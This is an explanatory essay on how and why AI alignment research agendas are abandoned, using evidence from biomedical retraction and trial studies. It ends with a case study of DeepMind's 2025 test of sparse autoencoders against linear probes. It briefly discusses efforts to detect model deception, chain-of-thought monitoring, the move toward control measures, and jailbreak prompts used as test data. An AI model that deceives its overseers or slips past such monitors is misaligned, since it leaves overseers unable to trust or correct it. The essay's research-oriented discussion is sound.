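# Stated and underlying reasons for dropping AI alignment research agendas

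## What dropping an alignment agenda means and which reasons are given

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe its aim as techniques "to ensure that AI systems do not cause harm". Much of the work happens within research agendas. An agenda is a named set of problems and methods that a group pursues because it expects them to help make AI systems safe. Groups take up and drop agendas fairly often. When they drop one, they often say that the results were disappointing, and sometimes that is the only reason. At other times, the group had run out of money, lost the person who cared most about the agenda, or found something more attractive to work on.

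Researchers do not always agree on which agendas are dead. On an online forum that many of them use, someone asked which alignment ideas people had "approximately" abandoned, and suggested six. When a reader asked for clarification, the asker said this meant only that people seemed to have stopped working on the ideas, not that they were right to stop. Readers still disputed some of the suggestions. Two thought that microscope AI (training a model and then studying what it has learned, without letting it act) was still active or due for a return. Another wrote that market making, a training scheme from a single post, was no more abandoned than other schemes for supervising strong systems, all of which were hard to get working. One reader thought the field had largely abandoned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns them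 by helping, but that it was basically the right idea.

### Terms

Most current alignment work concerns language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of text from enormous amounts of human writing. Developers then train the model further by having a person or another program score its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's judgements, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model is computing by examining the numbers inside it. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes scalable oversight as ensuring alignment where direct evaluation is impossible or impractical. People expect this to be the case once systems are better than their supervisors at the task.

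A group drops, or abandons, an agenda when the people who led it stop putting their main effort into it, whether or not they announce this. If they continue part of the work on a smaller scale, that is a downgrade. The stated reason is what the group or its members said publicly, at the time or later, about why they stopped. An underlying reason is a factor without which the agenda would have continued. There can be several underlying reasons, and the stated reason can be one of them.

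Coordinal Research, a start-up that built AI agents to do research, is a small example of a project that may have been dropped for several reasons. Early in 2026 a founder made a final push to improve the agents and build an app. Over a month, the agents' average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, rose from 0.547 to 1.624, for about $30,000 of computing. But a friend who tried the app could not figure out the interface. The founder, by then burned out, decided to stop unless someone funded the work, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving turned down a $1 million budget. By the founder's account, money was an underlying reason, since a grant would have kept the work going. Exhaustion and the failed demonstration probably were too. The benchmark result, the only thing here that resembles a test of the technical idea, was favourable.

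### Possible reasons

At least nine kinds of reason can lie behind a decision to stop.

- Evidence against the idea. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cited poor test results in 2025 when it downgraded its work on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into readable parts.
- Slow progress, without any one test that failed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave roughly this account in 2020 of its undisclosed research programme.
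- A deadline that rules out slow work. A team that expects dangerous systems in five years has little use for a theory that needs fifteen, even if it believes in the theory.
- Lack of money or computing power, as at Coordinal. Money also affects which ideas get far enough to be worth dropping. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) is a count of the leading companies' public safety papers by area, and its authors expected some approaches to move slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported them.
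- Departures. Some agendas depend on a champion, a person whose presence keeps them staffed, funded and defended. In Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), the writer found it unsurprising that OpenAI's Superalignment programme ended after both its leaders left.
- Fashion. The reviewers behind *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) noted a continuing turn from alignment towards control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model is misaligned. Some of that turn may be good judgement, and from outside the two look much the same.
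- A better opportunity. Most of the staff of Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, went on to build a commercial research assistant.
- Absorption, where an agenda's ideas continue inside other work, often under another name.
- The belief that the work is no longer needed.

One announcement can include more than one of these reasons. In *Retrospective* (2023), the founder of the alignment start-up AISafety.com blamed its failure on rapid advances in large language models and the inherent difficulty of start-ups. The first reason might count against the original plan, but the second would apply to any start-up.

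Absorption deserves a closer look, because from a distance it resembles failure. One of the six ideas on the forum list was the quantiliser. This is a system that starts from a range of actions known to be reasonably safe, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was at the start, which limits how far the search for reward can push the system into strange behaviour. As another participant in the thread pointed out, developers of language models have been doing something similar for years. They train the model to maximise

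E[*r*] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *r* is the reward, π is the trained model's distribution over answers and π₀ is the pretrained model's. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second, and β sets the price of moving. The match is loose, since the penalty restrains the average shift and puts no fixed cap on any single answer. But the purpose that quantilisers were meant to serve, optimising only so far from a safe starting point, is recognisably there. Safety was usually not the motive. According to the same participant, developers kept the penalty because the model's output turned to mush without it. The protection could also lapse without anyone deciding to remove it. If a developer trains in several stages and penalises each one only for its distance from the stage before, many small steps can add up to a large one.

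### Stopping because the problem looks solved

Some researchers now think the alignment problem is largely resolving itself. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) opens with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations Redwood Research and FAR.AI. He quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

Garriga-Alonso's argument in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* has two parts. First, language models absorb a good deal about human values from the text they train on, whereas nobody knew how to teach those values to older systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing millions of games against themselves. He describes current models as "really nice and somewhat naive", and says he is fairly but not fully convinced that models are coming to do what people intend. Second, he thinks developers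 can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. New models need a great deal of capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth.

He used to think otherwise, writing in an earlier Future of Life Institute profile, *Adrià Garriga Alonso*, that humanity would probably lose control of its future if things stayed as they were. He already assumed then that a superhuman AI would understand human values, but he thought nobody knew how to make a system pursue them. So the fact that models understand values cannot be all that changed his mind. He must have changed his mind mostly about whether models act on those values, and about how much time people have to correct them when they don't.

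His critics disagree with him on this point. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default?*, his opponent, Simon, replied that there may be only one attempt and that current methods are too weak to scale. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, said the crucial problem would be overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research granted that simple oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but thought a lot would stop working once models were far beyond human ability. Leike and Hubinger run teams whose work assumes that the problem is open, so one would expect them to say this. Their point still seems logically right to me, because good behaviour in models that people can check is limited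 evidence about models they cannot check.

Garriga-Alonso's argument, if correct, shows that the agendas he left had become unnecessary, or unnecessary for him, not that they were bad. In the discussion of his essay, he told Anthropic's researchers that their work was a good part of the reason for his confidence, and that the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit at once. His argument is about where one more researcher is useful. A lower estimate of the danger can also weaken the case for an agenda, even if nobody has tested the agenda itself. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

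### Why the reasons matter, and who records them

Funders and newcomers have little time to study each agenda, so they naturally read an abandonment as a verdict on the idea. If the real cause was a resignation or a rejected grant, they may pass over a direction that still works. The field's reputation is also at stake, because observers tend to credit a group with self-correction when it announces disappointing results and moves on. Self-correction here means abandoning a direction because of evidence against it, when more favorable results would have led the group to continue. Whether the stated reason caused the decision is therefore a separate question from how much warrant it has, meaning how far the reason, if true, shows that the direction is unpromising. Even a sincere reason can have very little warrant.

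The reasons people give for dropping an agenda deserve some suspicion. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 argues that alignment researchers came to justify their work by its expected consequences. Since the future could go many ways, they could nearly always find a scenario in which the work they already wanted to do looked valuable. The researcher also argues that the community was so reluctant to criticise powerful people that it did not become common knowledge whose reasoning was motivated, but thinks at least part of the field can learn from its mistakes. This is one participant's view, and it mostly concerns why people took research up, especially at AI companies. However, people who want to stop can justify that decision in the same way.

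Arb Research's annual survey of technical safety work is the closest thing to a public register of abandoned agendas. The first edition, in 2023, opened with the complaint that the field had almost no common knowledge of who was doing what, "what is abandoned and why", or what had only changed its name. Its editor added that the active agendas had changed completely in five years. One of the survey's stated purposes is to track things that "didn't pan out", and later editions list agendas known to be inactive in a section called the Graveyard.

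The Graveyard records little. In the 2024 review it had five main entries, none with a reason: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, MIRI's agent foundations work, "old-school OpenAI", David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge, and one project of the Alignment of Complex Systems Group. The OpenAI entry was mostly a list of fourteen people, with the retired names of two teams. The same review also listed Krueger's laboratory as an active group at Mila, in Montreal, so its Graveyard entry recorded a move. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) had only two Graveyard entries, half of Meta's research laboratory FAIR and the "science of evals", again without reasons. It listed Coordinal separately, among organisations that were active but had no public output that year.

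An agenda can also seem to disappear because reviewers change their categories. In 2023 the reviewers listed a project at Anthropic called externalised reasoning oversight, which aimed to make a model write out its reasoning so that people could check it. In 2024 they moved it to the agendas without public outputs. In 2025 chain-of-thought monitoring, which is much the same idea, had its own heading and 17 outputs. Someone who followed only the original name would have thought the idea had been abandoned when it was in fact becoming popular. The 2025 reviewers also reorganised the survey around types of solution and relied less on what they called charisma, which makes it harder to follow an agenda tied to one person or team from year to year.

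The reviewers say that they use only public information and spent about two hours on each entry in 2025. Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes an agenda as an abstraction that spans papers and organisations, held together by similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". However, for most of the agendas that the reviewers moved to the inactive or no-output lists, they asked the people involved whether the survey had missed any outputs or other work.

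## How to check whether an announced reason was the real one

When a group says it dropped an agenda because the results were disappointing, there are two things to check separately: whether that reason led to the decision, and whether it was justified. People often answer one question and assume they have answered the other.

### Cause and warrant

A stated reason caused the decision if the group would have continued the work without it, and it justifies the decision if it counts against the research direction itself. For example, a team might work on a lie detector for language models, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags false statements, then stop and announce that the results were poor. At least four different sequences of events could have led to that announcement.

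- The team had promised to stop unless the detector beat a cheap alternative, which was to ask the model a follow-up question. The detector lost on all five models that the team tried, and the team stopped. The reason caused the decision and has warrant.
- The team tried the detector for six weeks on one small model, got nowhere and lost heart. The poor results did cause the decision. But the model could barely tell true statements from false ones, so no detector would have worked on it, and the reason has little warrant.
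- Managers had already decided to move the team to a product when the detector lost the five-model comparison. They mentioned only the comparison. It did not cause the decision, but outsiders should still think less of the detector, because it did lose.
- The team's leader took a job elsewhere and nobody else wanted to run the project. Those who remained spoke of slow progress, though it was no slower than the year before. The reason did not cause the decision and has little warrant.

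Readers who learn about a team's motives may misjudge its evidence, either by giving a small-model result too much weight because the team was sincere or by dismissing a good comparison because a product was involved.

Causes can also overlap. If the detector fails its test in the month the grant runs out, and either event alone would have ended the work, then neither is strictly necessary to end it. It makes more sense to treat the two as a joint cause than to blame only the failed test.

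### How much a decision to stop tells an outsider

An outsider who cannot judge an agenda directly can still learn something when a group drops it. How much depends on how much more often groups drop unpromising agendas than promising ones. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is

odds after = odds before × P(drop | unpromising) / P(drop | promising)

where the odds are those that the agenda is unpromising, and the fraction is called the likelihood ratio. All the rates that follow are illustrative.

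Suppose an agenda is as likely to be unpromising as promising. If groups drop 60% of unpromising agendas and 20% of promising ones, the ratio of the two rates is 3, and news of a drop raises the probability that the agenda was unpromising from 50% to 75%. If a major funder has collapsed, so that groups drop 90% of unpromising agendas and 80% of promising ones, the ratio is 1.125 and the probability rises only to 53%. An outsider who does not know whether the money ran out, and gave a collapse a 50% chance beforehand, would average the rates to 75% and 50% and arrive at a probability of 60%.

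A published test result can be stronger evidence than the decision to drop the agenda. If 80% of unpromising agendas would fail the test, and only 20% of promising ones, a failure alone raises the probability that the agenda is unpromising from 50% to 80%. The later decision to stop adds little, because the group is mostly reacting to a result that the outsider has already counted. If groups drop 90% of unpromising agendas and 80% of promising ones after such a failure, perhaps because they also know of smaller unpublished problems, the probability rises from 80% to 82%. Multiplying the test's ratio of 4 by the earlier ratio of 3 would give 92%, but this counts the failure twice, since failed tests are one reason that groups drop unpromising agendas more often.

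An outsider who knows the cause therefore knows which pair of rates to use for the decision. The cause matters a great deal when the announcement is the only evidence, but less when the group has published good evidence, because anyone can then judge the test whatever the group's motives were.

### Stated reasons compared with other records

Too few abandoned alignment agendas have been documented for anyone to measure how often the stated reasons are accurate. Biomedicine has thousands of retracted papers and stopped clinical trials, and researchers there have compared the stated reasons with evidence from other sources.

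Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, read the retraction notices for all 2,047 articles that PubMed listed as retracted on 3 May 2012. They then looked for other accounts of the same cases, including news coverage and reports by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct allegations in federally funded research. These accounts changed the apparent cause of retraction in 158 cases. According to one notice, for example, the experiments had "flaws in methodological execution and data analysis", but an investigation at Harvard had found many instances of fabrication and falsification.

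Fang and colleagues attributed 67.4% of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to error. They thought the retraction notices had led earlier researchers to underestimate misconduct. Researchers often write the notices for their own retracted papers, and journals tend to print notices before the investigation is over. The investigations that the Office of Research Integrity concluded between 2001 and 2010 took more than 20 months on average. In 119 cases the journal gave no reason for the retraction.

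Other counts of misconduct are much lower. Nath and colleagues, in the digest *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, attributed 27.1% of 395 retractions between 1982 and 2002 to misconduct and 61.8% to error. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, which covers many disciplines, gives a 20% share for alleged misconduct. Definitions and samples differ, and plagiarism and duplicate publication account for about 24 percentage points of the figure from Fang and colleagues. For judging announcements, the 158 corrections matter more than the total. They make up only about 8% of the sample, so the comparison left most notices unchanged. But 8% is a minimum, since Fang and colleagues could correct a notice only when somebody else had left a record.

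A sponsor that stops a clinical trial early can enter a reason in the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to sort these reasons for 28,561 stopped trials. They then checked whether genetic evidence supported the idea behind each drug. If people with an altered version of a gene tend to develop a disease, a drug that acts on that gene's product has a better chance of treating it. Genetic evidence is therefore a rough measure of how promising a trial was, and it does not depend on what the sponsor wrote.

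Sponsors cited a shortage of participants in about 37% of the stopped trials, and a negative result, such as lack of efficacy, in only 7.6%. Where they cited a negative result, the odds that the drug had genetic support were 0.61 times the odds in the comparison trials, so the stated reason was informative about the drug. However, genetic support was also weaker in trials stopped for lack of participants, or for business or administrative reasons, which the researchers had not expected. In their reply to a reviewer, published in Nature Genetics' *Peer Review Information*, they suggested that sponsors may have had many reasons for stopping but entered only one. The stated reason may also have been true but resulted from a weak idea, since doctors may be slow to send patients to a trial they doubt.

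Trials that stopped because of COVID-19 showed no link with genetic support, which is what we would expect if the pandemic stopped good and bad trials alike. The reviewer pointed out that this is fairly weak evidence, because the group was small and the margin of error wide. Trials that stopped for negative results were less likely to have genetic support, but another reviewer worried that the large number of cancer trials might be producing this whole pattern. When Razuvayevskaya and colleagues separated them, the pattern held in both cancer (odds ratio 0.53) and other diseases (0.75).

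The trials also suggest that work stopped early ends for different reasons than work that is completed and fails. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite an estimate that safety problems and lack of efficacy explain 79% of all clinical failures. Among trials that stopped early, they put the figure at 12.7%. If research agendas are at all similar, one that ends before its planned test has probably ended for practical reasons.

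It seems normal for a decision to have several reasons. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median retracted paper had three. Anyone who reports only one has to choose which, and the choice affects the result. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* relied on an optional registry field limited to 160 characters. When a sponsor mentioned scientific data along with something else, the study always counted the data as the primary reason. Someone reading an announcement about a dropped alignment agenda can easily give scientific reasons the same priority.

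### Seven checks

Seven checks can help with a single abandonment. Some of them bear on the cause, some on the warrant, and a few on both.

The order of events can rule out an announced reason, because a test result cannot have caused a decision that the group made before it had the result. The dates that matter are when the team learned of the result, when it stopped hiring, and when it lost people or money, all of which can be months before the announcement. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*, a study of trials in mainland China, reports that the drug itself was the reason for stopping in 46.3% of the trials that had enrolled participants and 15.7% of those that had not. A trial without participants has no results of its own, so if the drug was the true reason for stopping one, the sponsor must have relied on information from elsewhere.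 Even when the dates fit, the announced reason may not be the real one, because a group that already wants to stop can wait for a bad result and then cite it.

Another check is whether the same shock hit comparable work. If a funder collapses and five similar teams close, including two with good results, money is the more likely cause. If only the team with the failed test closes, the test probably mattered. This check works best when the shock is unrelated to the quality of the research, as with the pandemic and the drug trials. It works badly when managers respond to a shortage by ranking their projects, because the shortage explains why they had to cut something, but the evidence may explain which project they chose. Some agendas have only one group working on them, so there is nothing to compare.

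A stopping criterion that the group set beforehand is probably the best evidence of why it stopped. Suppose the lie-detector team wrote in January that it would stop in December unless the detector beat the follow-up question, and it did stop in December. The team could not have known in January which result would be convenient. Other people need to be able to verify the criterion's date, because a team can easily misremember having set one. Even a verified criterion doesn't guarantee that stopping was justified, since the test may have been too hard or irrelevant. The lack of a criterion doesn't count for much, because people exploring a new idea seldom know in advance what failure would look like.

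Independent replication tests whether the stated reason was warranted. If a second team with nothing at stake repeats the test and the method fails again, the fault is probably in the method rather than in the first team's code. With the illustrative rates used earlier, a second independent failure would raise that probability from 80% to 94%. If both teams rely on the same flawed dataset, however, they are not independent, and the second failure may add almost no evidence. Replication also cannot show why the first team stopped. If someone later gets the method to work, the first team may still have been sincere, and even right to stop given what it knew.

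Another check is whether the people who left continued the work elsewhere. If they did, they evidently did not think the evidence had discredited the agenda, and the cause probably lay with their old employer. If they were free to continue but chose something else, they may have lost confidence in it. Neither inference is very strong, because people like to keep doing what they are good at, and a new employer may have no use for the old agenda.

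Sometimes a researcher's departure itself causes an agenda to be dropped. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, measured how the deaths of eminent scientists affected small subfields of the life sciences. They studied 452 scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and used the similarity of published articles to identify 3,076 subfields in which those scientists had worked. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of eminent scientists who were still alive, then compared how output changed in the two sets after the death (a difference-in-differences design). This method assumes that the two sets would have developed alike without the death, and their output had followed similar paths until then. Deaths help isolate the effect of a departure because they are not usually caused by the state of the scientist's research.

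Azoulay and colleagues found that after the scientist's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, even with the scientist's own papers excluded. The death gave nobody a new reason to doubt the ideas, so a decline in work after a champion leaves is poor evidence against an agenda.

After a star scientist's death, papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%, and within five years this rise had made up for the decline in papers by collaborators. Most of these newcomers had not been active in the subfield before, and they drew on different literature. The increase was largest among the most highly cited papers. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. The newcomers did not publish more overall, so they must have moved some of their effort from other subjects. A champion's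 departure can end one group's version of an idea and make room for someone else's. A resignation is harder to interpret than a death, because a leader may resign out of doubts about the agenda.

If a group drops an agenda for failing to meet some standard, one check is whether the replacement meets it. The lie-detector team might say that its method worked only on small models, then move to a method that nobody has tried on large models. In that case, failure on large models cannot have been the whole reason. But this check is easy to use unfairly. A group may reasonably expect more from an agenda after four years than from one after four months. It may also prefer the new work because it is cheaper, or because success would be worth more. And a group that applies its standard inconsistently can still be right about the old method.

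A final check is to compare accounts from different people and different years, since people can misremember even when they don't want to mislead. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives about their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been, and 58% of the later accounts did not agree with the earlier ones. Golden thought the executives might have forgotten, or might have wanted to make the past look better. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and found the problem less serious. They argued that researchers can use such reports if the measure used is reliable enough. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that they had not fully represented important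 parts of the original research. The dispute is about business strategy, not abandoned research, but it is a good reason to prefer what people wrote at the time.

It also matters who was free to speak. Employees may have signed agreements not to criticise the company, and researchers who live on grants may not want to embarrass a funder. If a manager and a critic who left on bad terms give the same reason, that is much stronger evidence than two managers agreeing. Agreement is weaker evidence when everyone has read the same retrospective, because their accounts are not independent. People who disagree may all be honest, since people in different parts of an organisation see different parts of a decision.

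### What carries over to alignment

The percentages from medicine do not apply to alignment research. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues had 28,561 stopped trials, whereas the list of inactive agendas in the 2024 survey of alignment work had five main entries. That is too few to estimate a useful average, so each case needs its own evidence. The bias may also be different. A scientist who commits fraud has an obvious motive to call it an error, while an alignment group that runs out of money has nothing so shameful to hide but may get some credit for saying that it changed its mind because of the evidence.

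Alignment also lacks the outside records that made the medical studies possible. It has no equivalent of the Office of Research Integrity, and no measure of an idea's promise that is as independent of the researchers as genetic evidence is of a trial's sponsor. The nearest substitute is how well the same idea later works for other researchers, which may take years to become clear. Witnesses are also less independent, because in a small field the same person can found one agenda, review its rival and advise the funder of both.

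Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. They expect insiders to take over where research needs expensive equipment, and change to be smoother where people work alone or in very small groups. They leave open whether the findings apply to industrial research. Alignment includes all three kinds of research. Training the largest models takes computing power that few organisations can afford, while some of the theory needs almost no equipment.

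Alignment research also has fewer potential newcomers than academic medicine. US medical schools and academic medical centres alone had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so many people could move into a field when its star scientist died. Even then, Azoulay and colleagues found signs that fewer did so where the star's collaborators held influential positions or received much of the funding, although these differences were not always statistically significant. When the champion of an alignment agenda leaves, there may be nobody to take over, and the agenda can go without researchers for years even though nobody has found a fault in it.

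The general method also works for alignment research. An outsider can compare an announcement with records that the group did not write, and can look for events that would have stopped the work whether or not it was good. Alignment has an advantage here because some groups explain their decision at length and publish the experiments behind it, while a clinical trial sponsor has only 160 characters to give a reason. With enough detail, outsiders can judge whether a stated reason justified the decision, even if they never find out whether it was the cause.

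### When an abandonment counts as self-correction

Abandoning an agenda counts as self-correction only if it meets four conditions. It is not enough that the group got poor results and reported them truthfully.

- The group had evidence against the direction before it decided to stop.
- The evidence has warrant. A promising agenda would probably have passed the test, and the test covered enough of the agenda to justify dropping as much as the group dropped.
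- The evidence influenced the people who made the decision, who may not be the people who ran the test.
- With better evidence the group would have continued, which means that it had the money, the staff and the permission to do so.

The second condition excludes the team that gave up after six weeks with one small model. It responded sincerely to what it saw, but it had learned very little about lie detectors. But if a narrow test shows that one version of a method fails, and the team drops only that version, it may well have corrected itself.

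The fourth condition is usually the hardest to establish, because it concerns something that did not happen. Good evidence for it would be a stopping criterion set before the test, or a similar project at the same organisation that passed its test and kept its staff. Without such evidence, an outsider can often say at most that the condition probably holds.

A later revival does not necessarily change the verdict. Better models or tools may make a method work five years after it failed a fair test, and the group could still have been right to stop when it did. If a team's detector failed in the month its grant ran out, the team meets the fourth condition only if a good result would have brought in new money, however honestly it describes the failure.

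## Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders, 2025

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a tool for turning a model's internal numbers into something people can read. In 2025 the team reported that autoencoders had performed worse than a much simpler method in a test, and said it would stop trying to improve them for the time being. It kept using them, so it had lowered the priority of the work without abandoning it completely. The decision is easier to check than most because the team published the test in detail and explained the decision again, at greater length, in December.

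### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. Researchers had largely given up on trying to interpret single neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. Arora, Wu and colleagues have since found neurons more usable than people thought, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

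Sparse autoencoders rest on a guess called the superposition hypothesis. On this view a model can represent far more concepts than it has numbers, because each concept, or feature, is a direction in the space of activations, and only a few features are active at once. The activations for a token are then roughly a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. The autoencoder is a small separate network that tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which works like this:

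1. Researchers take the list of activations *x* for one token.
2. An encoder turns it into a much longer list, *z* = *f*(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc). With the common choice of 32 times the length, *z* has 73,728 entries for Gemma 2 2B. The function *f* sets most of them to zero. Researchers call each entry a latent.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = *W*dec *z* + *b*dec. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the latents that are not zero.
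4. Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b*, over hundreds of millions of tokens, to make this loss as small as possible:

L = E[‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁]

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, so every active latent increases the loss, and λ sets by how much. Without the second term, an autoencoder with more latents than input dimensions could copy *x* perfectly and still not separate any concepts. Some later designs enforce sparsity directly, such as TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest entries of *z*.

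After training, researchers work out what a latent represents by collecting the texts that activate it most and usually asking a language model to describe what those texts have in common. They do not have to decide beforehand which concepts to look for. This is the main attraction for safety research, because an autoencoder might reveal something in a model that nobody had thought to test for.

### What the team hoped for in 2024

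Neel Nanda, who leads the team, wanted to be able to look inside a model and see whether it was being deceptive, according to t3n's *So will Google Deepmind KI-Systemen in den „Kopf“ schauen*, a German version of an MIT Technology Review article. In July 2024 the team released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its members also worked on better designs, and Senthooran Rajamanoharan was first author of the papers on two of them, which came out that April and July.

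Nanda, Engels and colleagues later explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had hoped sparse autoencoders would give them a readable version of any activation, which would have made much of interpretability far easier. They measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild the activations with a given number of active latents. But nobody knew a model's true features, so nobody could say what a somewhat lower error meant. They say they learned little either way in the first six months after Anthropic's October 2023 paper made the method popular.

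### The test of harmful intent

The team therefore looked for a task where success did not depend on anyone's idea of a good interpretation. In their 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared autoencoders with linear probes at detecting whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful, even if the model refuses.

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples labelled harmful or harmless. An autoencoder probe works the same way, but its inputs are a few latents instead of the raw activations.

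The team expected linear probes to do well on prompts like those in the training data, but thought probes using sparse autoencoders might do better on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe can use every activation, so it may pick up accidental patterns, such as formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few autoencoder latents, each representing a clear concept, should be less able to do this.

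The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in an out-of-distribution set. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are extra text meant to get past a model's safety training. Other prompts set an innocent task involving harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution prompts came from different sources than the training data and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the probes had not seen.

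Smith and colleagues scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the new kind of prompt. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it and did nearly perfectly on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

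The team suspected the comparison was unfair, because it had trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders on ordinary text and not on the model's own conversations. It trained them further on chat data and also trained new ones from scratch. The variations performed similarly. Extra training helped, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Part of the reason was that the autoencoder discarded information that mattered mainly on the new prompts. When the team trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's AUC fell by 0.048 on the new prompts, and by 0.039 after the extra chat training. On familiar prompts, it fell by about 0.002 or less.

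Autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, which led the team to realise that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team cleaned up the data before running the final comparison. The cleanup probably helped the linear probe too, so the reported results slightly understate what autoencoders contributed.

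### Would a good autoencoder have passed?

Smith and colleagues became unsure how much the failure proved. They wrote that in hindsight they were much more confused about whether even an optimal autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Their autoencoders may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could fail. A third possibility is that the accidental patterns have clean latents of their own, so nothing would make a sparse probe favor the real signal.

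A reader of the post made the stronger objection that a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have already defined and labelled. An autoencoder probe starts at a disadvantage because the latents contain less information than the activations. And if the model represents harmful intent slightly differently from the labels, an autoencoder that found the model's version would do worse than the linear probe, even though it had done what researchers wanted. The reader thought it would be more damning if autoencoders failed to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse.

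This argument seems right about the purpose of autoencoders. It is less convincing as a defence of their practical value, since people who want to monitor a model need to detect things they have defined. The linear probe also worked almost perfectly on prompts from other sources, so the model did have a direction for something very close to the labelled concept.

Another participant in the discussion, who had helped develop a method called SHIFT, thought autoencoders were most valuable when the labelled data needed to train a probe is unavailable. The SHIFT researchers took a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies, relying partly on gender. They used autoencoder latents to remove the influence of gender without any data that separated gender from profession. The participant admitted that deleting certain words also worked well, so the task was easier than it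 had looked, but maintained that harder cases would come up. Smith and colleagues' test could not have shown this advantage because it had plenty of labelled data.

If, for illustration, a good tool would lose this comparison half the time and a poor one nine times in ten, the loss raises the probability that autoencoders are a poor tool from 50% to just 64%. Smith and colleagues drew a similar conclusion, calling the result "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own".

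### The parallel results

The DeepMind researchers said they were persuaded by similar findings from other projects. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these, trained probes on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. It compared autoencoder probes with five standard methods, including in conditions chosen because autoencoders should help there: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and new kinds of data.

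For most of these comparisons, the researchers imitated someone choosing between tools. They picked whichever method did best on validation data, recorded its score on separate test data, then repeated the process with autoencoder probes among the options. Under normal conditions they picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including these probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them did not meaningfully help with scarce data or uneven classes either. With wrong labels or new kinds of data, the researchers compared autoencoder probes directly with an ordinary linear probe, and the autoencoder probes did no better.

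One of their examples shows how a latent can fail on new data. A latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 when they translated the text into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the concept.

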